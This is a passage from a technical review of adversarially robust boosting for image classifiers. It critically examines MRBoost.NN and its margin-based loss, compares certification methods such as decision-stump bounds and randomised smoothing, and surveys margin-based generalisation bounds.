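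Adversarial training tends to overfit. Past a certain point, robust accuracy on unseen images falls as training continues. Researchers therefore often report the best network saved during training, called the best checkpoint, along with the last one. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent:

| Data | Cross-entropy, best | MCE, best | Cross-entropy, last | MCE, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.09 | 53.25 | 42.76 | 46.78 |
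| CIFAR-10 | 50.95 | 51.86 | 46.39 | 48.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.09 | 28.25 | 22.96 | 24.93 |

MCE adds about one point at the best checkpoint and two to four points at the last. Its larger effect is therefore to reduce overfitting, perhaps because it works mostly as a penalty on uneven scores, though nobody has tested that penalty separately here. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, barely changed on CIFAR-100, and rose by 0.6 points on SVHN.

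A new loss can make a network look robust by weakening the standard attack. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network with MCE in place of cross-entropy and report that accuracy went from 50.95% to 51.19%. But 50.95% is again the figure for plain adversarial training. If the starting point should have been 51.86%, the new attack removed 0.67 of the 0.91 points that MCE training had added. If they attacked the plain network by mistake, the result is not evidence about MCE training. Even a correct version would be a weak test, because an attacker can raise the averaged MCE by spreading apart the scores of the wrong classes without reducing the true class's lead over the closest wrong class.

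The AutoAttack results are better evidence. For these, Zhang and colleagues trained a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 and combined MCE with several improved forms of adversarial training:

- TRADES penalises differences between a network's predictions on the original and the perturbed image.
- MART gives extra weight to examples that the network is unsure of or gets wrong.
- GAIR reweights examples by how close they seem to be to the decision boundary.
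- AWP perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images.

Each cell gives robust accuracy, in per cent, first without MCE and then with it. The CW attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, directly reduces the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Training method | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.12 → 55.40 | 53.28 → 53.46 | 50.13 → 52.07 |
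| TRADES | 54.97 → 56.23 | 49.51 → 49.49 | 51.92 → 52.40 |
| MART | 55.75 → 56.31 | 52.57 → 54.24 | 50.85 → 52.81 |
| GAIR | 58.99 → 61.79 | 49.44 → 49.94 | 44.04 → 44.22 |
| AWP | 57.37 → 58.40 | 55.40 → 56.23 | 53.67 → 54.69 |

Under AutoAttack, MCE adds 1.94 points to plain adversarial training and 1.02 to AWP, the strongest method in the table. These gains are unlikely to come from a weakness in PGD.

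The other rows are less convincing. With GAIR, MCE adds 2.80 points under PGD-20 but only 0.18 under AutoAttack, which is a better attack. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GAIR's robustness comes partly from unhelpful gradients.

For TRADES, the CW attack unusually lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack does, so accuracy under CW is the better measure of robustness, and MCE does not change it. The TRADES comparison also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the version with MCE has a second penalty of the same strength, calculated on the reversed scores.

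### Five boosted networks

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues boosted five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with epsilon at 8/255 and 100 passes over the data per round. They took the best checkpoint after each round and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. They mention no separate validation images, so they probably chose the checkpoints by accuracy on the test images, which would make all the figures slightly too high.

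With inherited parameters, robust accuracy rose from 51.92% for one network to 52.97% for two, 53.62% for three, 54.26% for four and 54.42% for five. The fifth network added only 0.16 points. Clean accuracy also rose, from 81.34% to 86.16%, although robust training methods often improve one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other.

They compared this with three alternatives:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
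|---|---|---|
| MRBoost.NN, five networks | 86.16 | 54.42 |
| Greedy robust boosting, five networks | 82.78 | 53.28 |
| One deeper network | 82.67 | 52.32 |
| Five networks trained jointly | 82.61 | 51.73 |

The deeper network is a ResNet-152 with about 58 million parameters, slightly more than the 56 million of five ResNet-18s. The ResNet-152 and the jointly trained networks were all trained adversarially with ordinary cross-entropy.

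Zhang and colleagues slightly changed greedy robust boosting for this comparison. Abernethy and colleagues, who proposed the method, wanted to save training time, so they trained small networks briefly and also learned a weight for each. Zhang and colleagues gave each network the same 100 passes as in MRBoost.NN and weighted the networks equally. They also tried inherited parameters, which improved the result from 52.92% to 53.28%. The comparison therefore tests the two training objectives fairly on one schedule, but it doesn't test whether the original method saves training time.

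### How much is due to the loss

MRBoost.NN differs from greedy robust boosting in two main ways. It uses MCE instead of cross-entropy, and it computes the loss on the new network's scores alone. Greedy robust boosting computes the loss on the average scores of the whole ensemble, so the new network is trained to correct the ensemble's remaining errors.

The headline comparison changes both at once. MRBoost.NN finishes 1.14 points ahead of greedy robust boosting, which is 114 of the 10,000 test images. But it was already 0.95 points ahead after one network, before there was any boosting to do. An appendix separates the two differences by running each method with each way of computing the loss:

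| Method | Loss computed on | Starting parameters | One network | Five networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy robust boosting | whole ensemble | random | 51.05 | 52.92 | 1.87 |
| Greedy robust boosting | whole ensemble | inherited | 50.97 | 53.28 | 2.31 |
| Greedy robust boosting | new network | random | 50.95 | 51.99 | 1.04 |
| Greedy robust boosting | new network | inherited | 51.04 | 52.52 | 1.48 |
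| MRBoost.NN | whole ensemble | random | 51.80 | 54.01 | 2.21 |
| MRBoost.NN | whole ensemble | inherited | 51.68 | 54.00 | 2.32 |
| MRBoost.NN | new network | random | 51.83 | 54.13 | 2.30 |
| MRBoost.NN | new network | inherited | 51.92 | 54.42 | 2.50 |

When both methods compute the loss on the whole ensemble and use inherited parameters, each gains about 2.3 points over five rounds. MRBoost.NN is 0.71 points ahead at the start and 0.72 at the end, so almost all of its lead comes from training the first network with MCE.

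MRBoost.NN gains about one point more than greedy robust boosting when both compute the loss on the new network alone. This suggests that MCE, or the attack that uses it, makes later networks more useful in this setting. However, Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the attack in this variant of greedy robust boosting still targets the whole ensemble. If it targets only the new network, the version with random starting parameters is just five separately trained networks, so we would expect its gain to be small.

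Computing the loss on the new network alone seems to matter more for clean accuracy. The four ensembles trained this way reach 85.3% to 86.2%, while the other four reach 81.4% to 84.7%.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, but the first-round results in the table give a rough idea. All four versions of a method are the same experiment in that round, because there is no earlier network to inherit from or average with. The four results lie between 51.68% and 51.92% for MRBoost.NN, and between 50.95% and 51.05% for greedy robust boosting. The gap of about 0.8 points between the two methods is several times larger than the variation within each, so the effect of MCE on the first network looks real, at least under PGD-20. The benefit of inherited parameters for MRBoost.NN is much less certain, at 0.29 points with one way of computing the loss and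 −0.01 with the other.

Two further experiments appear only in the proceedings version by Zhang and colleagues, next to a leftover note to add the details. On SVHN, greedy robust boosting rises from 42.87% to 47.17% over five rounds and MRBoost.NN from 46.80% to 50.85%. On CIFAR-100, greedy robust boosting rises from 22.95% to 30.69% and MRBoost.NN from 24.38% to 31.71%, though greedy robust boosting is slightly ahead after two and three rounds. MRBoost.NN finishes ahead on both data sets but gains slightly less from boosting, which again suggests that its lead comes from the loss and not the boosting.

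The first-round figures in these two experiments are close to the last-pass results for single networks, not their best-checkpoint results, so Zhang and colleagues probably used the last network of each round. If so, boosting on SVHN didn't make up for the overfitting, since five boosted networks reached 50.85%, while a single network with MCE reached 53.25% at its best checkpoint. On CIFAR-100, the five networks did better than the best single network, with 31.71% against 28.25%.

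### Boosting against one larger network

Zhang and colleagues conclude that boosting can outperform larger networks trained end to end. MCE isn't the only reason, because greedy robust boosting, which uses plain cross-entropy, also beats the deeper network by 0.96 points and the jointly trained networks by 1.55. But boosting used more computation. In round five, every attack step runs through five networks. Counting ten attack steps and one training step per batch, five rounds take nearly three times the computation of training five networks jointly for 100 passes. If the first round takes two hours, all five would take about 28, whereas their statement that running time grows linearly with the number of networks implies 10. They cite earlier research to argue that longer training wouldn't have helped the larger models.

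The comparison also depends on which larger network is used. In the paper's own results, a single WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training and cross-entropy has 54.12% robust accuracy under PGD-20, close to the 54.42% of the five boosted networks. It reaches 55.40% with MCE and 58.40% with both AWP and MCE. This network has about 46 million parameters, fewer than the ensemble, but needs more computation per image. The experiments therefore show that boosting beats a ResNet-152 and a joint ensemble of ResNet-18s, but not that it beats large networks in general.

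Dbouk and Shanbhag reached a similar conclusion a year later. They agree that MRBoost makes a given type of network more robust, at about four times the computation, but they found that a larger adversarially trained network can be just as robust with the same computing needs. They therefore consider such boosting obsolete when a classifier must be both robust and efficient. They compared complete ensembles and didn't isolate the effect of MCE, for which there seems to be little independent evidence.

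Zhang and colleagues also report no margins, robust or otherwise, for any ensemble in their 2022 experiments, although the method is named after the margin. Their accuracies are for test images, so they don't show whether the minimum robust margin on the training set rose from round to round or was ever positive. Nor did they run AutoAttack on the boosted ensembles. For the single WideResNet-34-10, accuracy was 4.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 with plain adversarial training, and 3.3 points lower with MCE. A similar drop would put the five boosted networks at about 50% or 51%. Since the two attacks differ this much, the 1.14-point lead under PGD-20 could easily grow or vanish under AutoAttack.

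## Measuring the robust margin of a trained ensemble

Nobody can check every perturbation of every training example, so in practice we can only trap the minimum robust margin between two numbers. An attack gives the upper one. Whatever perturbation it finds, the smallest margin in the epsilon-ball is at most the margin there. A certificate gives the lower one, because it proves that no perturbation in the ball brings the margin below a certain value. For a single example,

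$$\text{certificate}\;\le\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{mg}(Q,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\mathrm{mg}(Q,x+\delta_{\text{found}},y)$$

Suppose we have both numbers for three training examples:

| Example | Certificate | Lowest margin found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The minimum robust margin lies between −0.10 and 0.20, so we don't yet know whether the ensemble has 100% robust accuracy on these examples. Further work on example 3 can't change the minimum, since its margin is at least 0.25 and example 2's is at most 0.20. A tighter certificate for example 2 could settle the question, because the other two examples already have positive certificates.

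A single perturbation that gives one training example a negative margin is enough to prove that the minimum robust margin is negative, but proving that it is positive requires a positive certificate for every training example. A failed attack doesn't establish the sign of the minimum, and neither does a negative certificate, which may only mean that the proof method was too crude.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

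Robust accuracy counts how many margins are positive and ignores their size. Here are three ensembles on the same ten training examples:

| Margins under the worst perturbation | Robust accuracy | Minimum robust margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on all ten | 100% | 0.01 |
| 0.8 on nine, −0.1 on one | 90% | −0.1 |
| 0.1 on nine, −0.9 on one | 90% | −0.9 |

On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a single misclassified image leaves robust accuracy at 99.998% and makes the minimum negative.

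To measure the margin, an attack has to continue after the label changes. If it stops at the first misclassification, it may record a margin of −0.05 for an example whose worst margin is −0.6. Since votes have no gradient, the attack has to follow the gradient of the members' scores instead. The experimenter then counts the votes at the perturbation it finds.

### Attacking the ensemble as it is used

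A gradient attack optimizes a single number, so it must combine the ensemble members' outputs. If it combines them differently from the defence, it can miss perturbations that would have worked.

This happened in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). Their defence picks at random between an adversarially trained network and a second, more fragile one, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in their main results. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

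The attack worked on the weighted average of the networks' scores, which the defence never computes, and running it for more steps doesn't fix that. They were otherwise fairly careful. They used the exact probabilities, ran the attack for 100 steps, five times as many as in training, and checked that it had converged.

A made-up case with two classes shows how the mismatch does its damage. Suppose the attacker can choose between perturbations A and B:

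| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True class's lead in network 1's scores (weight 0.8) | 1 | −1 |
| True class's lead in network 2's scores (weight 0.2) | −20 | −2 |
| Weighted average of the leads | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Weighted average probability of the true class | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy when one network is picked at random | 80% | 0% |
| Margin of a weighted vote | 0.6 | −1 |

An attack on the average score selects A because network 2's lead drops so far. But under A, network 1 is still right, and it handles 80% of the images. An attack on the average probability selects B, which fools both networks. A probability can't go below zero, so this attack gains almost nothing by pushing network 2 further once it is wrong. For an ensemble that averages its scores, as MRBoost.NN does, A would be the correct choice.

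Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the defence with a nine-layer network and tried several attacks:

| Model and attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Defence, no attack | 79.08 |
| Defence, attack on average scores | 60.72 |
| Defence, attack on network 1 alone | 54.60 |
| Defence, attack on average probabilities | 37.37 |
| One adversarially trained network, PGD-20 | 45.08 |

The third row should have been a warning. An attack on the first network alone did more damage than the attack on both, which can only happen if the attack on both is weak.

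We can nearly predict the 37.37% from the first network's robust accuracy of 45.08%. Dbouk and Shanbhag noted that the second network has no robust accuracy, so on images where the first network is robust, the attacker fools the second and accuracy is 80%. These images contribute 0.8 × 45.08% = 36.1%. The second network can add to this only on images where the attacker can fool each network separately but not both with the same perturbation. If the rebuilt defence also used weights of 0.8 and 0.2, such images would have to make up only about 6.5% of the total to explain the remaining 1.3 percentage points.

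Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that picking between two networks at random beats the better one exactly when the share of such images is larger than the difference between the two networks' robust error rates. Here that difference is about 45 percentage points. If the condition holds, the best probabilities are one half each; otherwise, the defender might as well use the better network alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) presents their attack on the defence.

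The same images matter for a vote, but two equally weighted voters tie on them. A positive margin requires at least three voters, no two of which fail together.

### Adding up separate worst cases

The simplest way to certify an ensemble is to certify its members one by one and add up the results. Writing $m_i$ for member i's margin over a given wrong class,

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i Q_i\,m_i(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_i Q_i\,\min_{\delta}\,m_i(x+\delta)$$

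The right side lets the attacker use a different perturbation against each member, as does the stricter weak learning condition of greedy robust boosting. The two sides are equal if one perturbation is the worst for every member, but the bound can be useless if the members fail at different perturbations. For example, three equally weighted voters, no two of which fail at the same perturbation, have a true margin of at least 1/3, but the bound is −1 if the attacker can fool each of them with some perturbation. In the earlier example with error intervals, the bound is also −1, while the true margin is 17/19.

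### Exact margins for stumps, bounds for trees

For decision stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, compute the worst margin exactly. Each stump reads one feature, and an l-infinity attacker can shift every feature independently. So it is enough to find the worst shift for each feature and add up:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,F(x+\delta)=\sum_k\;\min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{s\in S_k} y\,f_s(x_k+\delta_k)$$

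where F is the ensemble's score and $S_k$ is the set of stumps that read feature k. The inner sum changes only when the feature crosses a stump's threshold, so the program sorts the thresholds and checks the stretches between them. For T stumps, the time per input grows like T log T.

Grouping the stumps by feature makes the result exact. Suppose a feature has the value 0.50 and epsilon is 0.1. One stump is correct for values above 0.45 and another for values below 0.55, and each adds 1 when correct and −1 when wrong. Adding each stump's separate worst case gives −2. But no value is both below 0.45 and above 0.55, so the true worst case is 0.

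Deeper trees read several features each, and computing the exact margin of an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein fall back on separate worst cases there. For each tree, they list the leaves that a perturbed input could reach and take the worst one. They also ran a much slower exact solver, which reveals how loose the bound is. These are robust error rates on test data, in per cent, for telling handwritten 2s from 6s and for cod-rna, a data set with few features:

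| Data | Training | Exact | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 6, epsilon 0.3 | ordinary | 89.6 | 100 |
| 2 or 6, epsilon 0.3 | on the bound | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| cod-rna, epsilon 0.025 | ordinary | 37.6 | 47.1 |
| cod-rna, epsilon 0.025 | on the bound | 21.3 | 21.4 |

The bound is loose for ordinary trees and nearly exact for trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to do well on it. On the digits, these robust trees almost always split at pixel values between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and an attacker who can move them by 0.3 usually can't push them across such a threshold. The trees' outputs therefore seldom change, and taking each tree's worst case separately loosens the bound only a little.

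Training on the bound discourages ensembles that are robust only because their members fail at different perturbations, since the bound doesn't count that kind of robustness. A tight bound after such training is therefore no evidence that the members' separate worst cases are a good guide to the robustness of ensembles in general.

For stumps, we can measure how much this harms robustness by training on the exact loss instead. Doing so cut robust error from 8.9% to 6.7% on a task with two kinds of traffic sign, but gave slightly worse results on some other data and took about four times as long. So the harm was modest for stumps, though they have far fewer ways to disagree than neural networks.

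Andriushchenko and Hein also keep boosting's reweighting of examples, which MRBoost.NN drops. With their exponential loss, an example's weight when fitting the next tree is e raised to minus its certified margin so far, so examples with the smallest margins count most. Each new tree provably lowers the bound on the robust training loss. They recommend the method mainly for tabular data. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, the trees had 25.3% certified robust accuracy and only 41.5% clean accuracy.

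### Choosing weights to raise the certificate

Neural networks allow something in between exact margins and separate worst cases. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, choose the weights of already trained networks so as to raise a certified margin. (They call the method RobBoost, the label that Zhang and colleagues later used for greedy robust boosting, but the methods are different.)

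For each network t, training example and wrong class, a verification program finds a linear function that stays below the network's margin throughout the ball, $m_t(x+\delta)\ge c_t+L_t\cdot\delta$. The weighted sum of these functions stays below the ensemble's margin, and the worst case of a linear function has a formula. Against an l-infinity attacker, the certificate is

$$M(Q)=\sum_t Q_t\,c_t-\epsilon\,\Big\|\sum_t Q_t\,L_t\Big\|_1$$

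The vectors $L_t$ are added before the norm is taken, so opposite sensitivities can cancel. Suppose there are two input values and epsilon is 0.1. Network 1 has c = 1 and L = (10, 4), so its certificate is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. Network 2 has c = 1 and L = (−8, 4), so its certificate is −0.2. The average of the two certificates is −0.3, but averaging the linear functions first gives L = (1, 4) and a certificate of 0.5. With weights of 4/9 and 5/9, the sensitivities to the first input value cancel completely and the certificate rises to 0.6.

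Before choosing the weights, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh discard the training data on which every network has a negative certificate, on the grounds that an ensemble can't help there, but the example above is a counterexample. At epsilon 8/255, this step removes 14.11% of the CIFAR-10 data. The final certificates are still valid, but the weights may not be the best available.

The weights minimise the sum of max(1 − M, 0) over all examples and wrong classes, after the program has divided each network's scores by their typical size to make the margins comparable. Maximising the smallest certificate M instead would be a linear program. Its optimum would be a guaranteed lower bound on the highest minimum robust margin that these networks can reach by reweighting. The earlier program over recorded attacks gives the corresponding upper bound, if both programs use the same scaled scores. For all of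 CIFAR-10, the linear program would contain about 1.4 billion absolute values, so one would probably have to start with the examples that have the lowest certificates.

The gains were small. The table gives percentage error rates on test images. Verified error is the share of images without a positive certificate. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data and weights | Verified error | PGD error |
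|---|---|---|
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3, equal | 38.60 | 19.92 |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3, chosen | 36.61 | 19.53 |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255, equal | 74.50 | 71.09 |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255, chosen | 74.27 | 69.14 |

Taken at face value, the verified and PGD errors put the robust accuracy of the reweighted MNIST ensemble between 63.4% and 80.5%. But every PGD and clean error in the paper's main comparison is a whole multiple of 1/256, so these errors were probably measured on only 256 images. In that case, the improvement in PGD error from 19.92% to 19.53% is a difference of one image. The verified errors don't follow this pattern and presumably cover many more images.

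After reweighting, 37.42% of the MNIST training images still had no positive certificate, so the certified minimum margin was below zero. In another experiment, five MNIST networks each saw a different random 80% of the pixels. The best single network had a verified error of 42.98%, compared with 43.94% for the ensemble with equal weights and 42.84% with the chosen weights. Training networks one after another to raise the ensemble's certificate worked better. The first two or three networks brought most of the improvement, lowering verified error on MNIST from 39.8% to 34.6%, and it was hard to lower the error further by adding more.

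### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing certifies robustness without analysing the network's internals. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common class. This is a weighted vote with one voter for each possible noise vector, so it has a margin in the usual sense.

With two classes, let p be the share of noisy copies that get the true class, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. After a perturbation of Euclidean length r, that share is still at least

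$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

and the margin is twice the share minus 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 97.7%, the margin is 0.95 at the original input and at least 0.68 after any perturbation of length 0.5. The guarantee runs out at length 1.

An ensemble can raise p by making the scores vary less under noise. Suppose the true class's lead in one network varies normally with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The lead is positive 84.1% of the time, and the guarantee covers perturbations up to length 0.5. Averaging four such networks with independent variation halves the standard deviation and doubles the guaranteed length to 1. If the variation has a correlation of 0.5 between networks, the guaranteed length is only 0.63.

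*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) analyses this effect for ensembles that mix training methods, and uses the analysis to derive the ensemble weights. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) combined weighted ensembles with smoothing to get a certificate, when most work on robust ensembles had only experimental support.

These certificates cover the vote over noisy copies, not the ensemble without noise. They hold only with high probability, because the defender has to estimate p from a sample. They are also suited to Euclidean attackers. An l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 contains perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.74, so a Euclidean guarantee would need a radius of at least 1.74 to cover it. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison because it was competitive only for small l-infinity balls.

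### Independent comparisons with MRBoost

Dbouk and Shanbhag found that a larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost with the same amount of computation. They measured the computation needed to classify an image after training, which is high for a boosted ensemble because every member has to run. They also propose BARRE, which uses boosting to train an ensemble that picks one member at random for each image. They report that BARRE is about as robust as MRBoost and uses a fraction of the computation.

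Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that choosing randomly between two networks, each of which an attacker can fool on half the images, can't bring the error under attack below 25%. Reaching 25% would require that no single perturbation fools both networks, and they note that the transfer of perturbations between networks makes this very hard to approach. Their comparison with MRBoost uses robust accuracy, so it doesn't show which method produces the larger minimum robust margin.

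The RobustBench leaderboard cannot settle that either. Its entries are AutoAttack accuracies, so the PGD-20 results for MRBoost.NN are not comparable with them, and an ensemble could rank high even with a negative minimum robust margin on its training set.

### Judging a claimed result

1. Find out what the number describes. It matters whether it comes from training or test images, how many there were, which norm and epsilon the attacker had, and whether the margins are in votes or scores. Margins in scores mean little until someone fixes the scale.
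2. Attack the combination rule that the finished ensemble uses. Then attack each member alone, test the ensemble on those perturbations too, and keep the lowest margin found for each example. If the attack on a single member does more damage, the attack on the ensemble is faulty.
3. Raise epsilon until the attacker can turn every image grey. If accuracy is still above chance, the attack is broken.
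4. If the claim is that the minimum robust margin is positive, look for a positive certificate on every training example. If the claim is that ensemble A has a larger minimum than ensemble B, the lowest certificate for A has to be higher than the lowest margin that an attack found for B.
5. Compare the ensemble with a single network that needs the same computation per image, under the same attacks.

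## What the generalisation bounds prove

Most of the theorems so far concern the training set, but a defence has to work on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues expect large robust margins to help with this because large-margin classifiers tend to generalise well, and they cite two theoretical papers from 2018 for the adversarial case.

The theory consists of generalisation bounds, which are theorems guaranteeing that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most some quantity measured on the training data plus a term for the complexity of the class of classifiers. They assume that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

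### Votes without an attacker

Schapire and colleagues proved the original margin bound for votes in 1998. It covers two classes, n training examples and a finite set H of base classifiers. In the form in which Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, restate it, every weighted vote satisfies

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\; s_\gamma + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

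where $s_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, and c is a constant. (A further term, for the confidence level, is usually tiny.) A higher threshold γ makes the square root smaller, but more training examples then fall below the threshold. The number of voters doesn't appear at all, which is how the bound accounts for AdaBoost's thousand trees doing no harm.

The proof approximates the ensemble with an equal-weight vote of N base classifiers, drawn at random according to the ensemble weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, the smaller ensemble's margin at a given input falls short of the full ensemble's by more than γ/2 with probability at most $e^{-\gamma^2N/8}$. There are at most $|H|^N$ such smaller ensembles. If N is around ln n/γ², this is few enough for the training data to be representative for all of them at once. Ensembles with larger margins can be approximated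 with fewer classifiers.

Leo Breiman showed in 1999 that the square root can go if every training margin exceeds γ:

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\; c\,\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{\gamma^2 n}$$

Suppose there are 50,000 examples with ten features, and the base classifiers are decision stumps. With 256 possible thresholds per feature and two directions, there are 5,120 stumps. If γ = 0.3 and c = 1, the square-root bound is 0.14 and Breiman's is 0.02. This difference looks like a strong argument for maximising the minimum margin.

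It is weaker than it looks, because Gao and Zhou proved a bound in 2013 that tolerates a few bad examples. Writing K for the fraction in Breiman's bound, theirs is

$$s_\gamma + c\,\big(\sqrt{s_\gamma K}+K\big)$$

If 1% of the examples have margins below 0.3, this comes to 0.045 for the stumps, again with c = 1. An ensemble whose margins are all just above 0.1 gets 0.18. So an ensemble with a lower minimum margin, even a negative one, can have a much better guarantee if only a few examples have low margins.

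The recent refinements mostly remove logarithms. Larsen and Schalburg replace ln n under the root by ln(e/$s_\gamma$), which matches a known lower bound up to constant factors. For infinite sets of base classifiers, ln|H| is usually replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) proves a bound for such sets that is within a very slowly growing factor of the best possible. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) removes that factor for votes with every training margin above γ, which determines AdaBoost's worst-case error up to constants.

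A large margin is enough for a good error guarantee but not the best possible one. Høgsgaard and Larsen prove that a majority vote of three AdaBoost ensembles, each trained on separate data, has a worst-case average error lower than a single AdaBoost ensemble's by a logarithmic factor, and that this error can't be improved further.

### Putting the attacker into the bound

To extend these results, we replace each margin with its minimum over the epsilon-ball. For a single classifier chosen before seeing the data, the share of robust failures among the training examples estimates the share among new examples, just as it does for ordinary errors. But training selects a classifier from a large class, and taking the minimum over perturbations can make that class more flexible.

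A common measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each training example and see how well the best function in the class lines up with the tosses:

$$\mathfrak{R}(F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

A class that can match any pattern of tosses will fit noise. For the robust version, the functions are the robust margins of the classifiers. With 95% confidence, every classifier in the class then satisfies

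$$\text{robust error on new data}\;\le\; s^{\mathrm{rob}}_\gamma+\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathfrak{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

where $s^{\mathrm{rob}}_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a robust margin below γ. If the minimum robust margin is at least γ, this share is zero. What remains is to bound $\mathfrak{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$, and the two papers that Zhang and colleagues cite do this for particular models.

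Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, move the attack from the loss into the classifier. For a linear score, the transformed classifier is exact, because the attacker subtracts epsilon times the dual norm of the weights. If the weights have Euclidean length at most $M_2$ and dual norm at most $M_*$, and the inputs have length at most R, then

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}\;\le\;\frac{M_2R}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\epsilon M_*}{2\sqrt n}$$

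The attack adds a term to the bound that is proportional to epsilon and shrinks with more data at the same rate as the ordinary term. Khim and Loh conclude that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation.

The bound for neural networks relies on an upper bound on the effect of the attack. The network is unrolled into a tree with one branch for every path from input to output, and the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each path. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the input is 1, the true class is +1, and the network has two hidden neurons that both pass on any positive input unchanged. The output is three times one neuron minus twice the other, so the score equals the input. With epsilon at 0.5, the lowest score is 0.5. In the tree, the attacker can lower the input on the path with weight 3 and raise it on the path with weight −2, which gives 3 × 0.5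 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5. The bound for networks holds, but it uses the tree's training loss, which may be high even when the network is robust.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) reach a less optimistic conclusion for l-infinity attacks in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. For two-class linear classifiers, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on the robust complexity. This complexity is never smaller than the ordinary complexity, and it grows with the number of input values unless the sum of the absolute weights has a fixed limit. The same growth is implicit in $M_*$, which can be as large as √d times $M_2$ for d input values. They extend the upper bound to multi-class linear classifiers.

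For neural networks, they prove that the robust complexity also depends on dimension. Their upper bound covers only ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and it uses a surrogate that overestimates the attacker's effect. The bound does not depend explicitly on dimension if the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights is bounded. In their experiments, penalising that sum reduced the generalisation error under attack, and the robust generalisation gap widened as the dimension grew.

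A lower bound on complexity applies to a whole class of classifiers, so it does not prove that the one training finds will do badly. But some problems do require more data for robustness. Yin and colleagues report that Schmidt and colleagues showed this for two classes of data with spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, where a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes on the order of √d.

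The two papers give Zhang and colleagues only partial support. They justify large robust margins for linear classifiers and, through surrogates, for some networks, but these models are not weighted votes of arbitrary classifiers. The theorems show that large margins are sufficient for robust generalisation when the class is simple enough. They don't show that large margins are necessary, and a new image is safe if its robust margin is positive, however small.

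### Which norm to hold fixed

A linear classifier's margin means nothing until something fixes the scale of its weights, and the choice of norm affects the guarantee. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, work this out from a bound by Awasthi and colleagues (2020). Suppose the attacker is l-infinity bounded and the weights have an $\ell_r$ norm of at most $W_r$, where r = 1 means the sum of absolute values and r = 2 the Euclidean length. Then

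$$\mathfrak{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}\;\le\;\mathfrak{R}+\frac{\epsilon\,W_r}{2\sqrt n}\,d^{\,1-1/r}$$

The factor that depends on d equals 1 when r = 1 and √d when r = 2. Awasthi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. On this basis, both they and Yin and colleagues recommended limiting the sum of absolute weights to defend against l-infinity attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that $W_r$ also depends on r, because fitting the same data may require one norm to be much larger than the other.

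Their result for maximisers of the robust margin assumes that some weight vector w* classifies all the data correctly under attack. The classifier that maximises the minimum robust margin, with a norm no larger than that of w*, then has a robust error on new data of order

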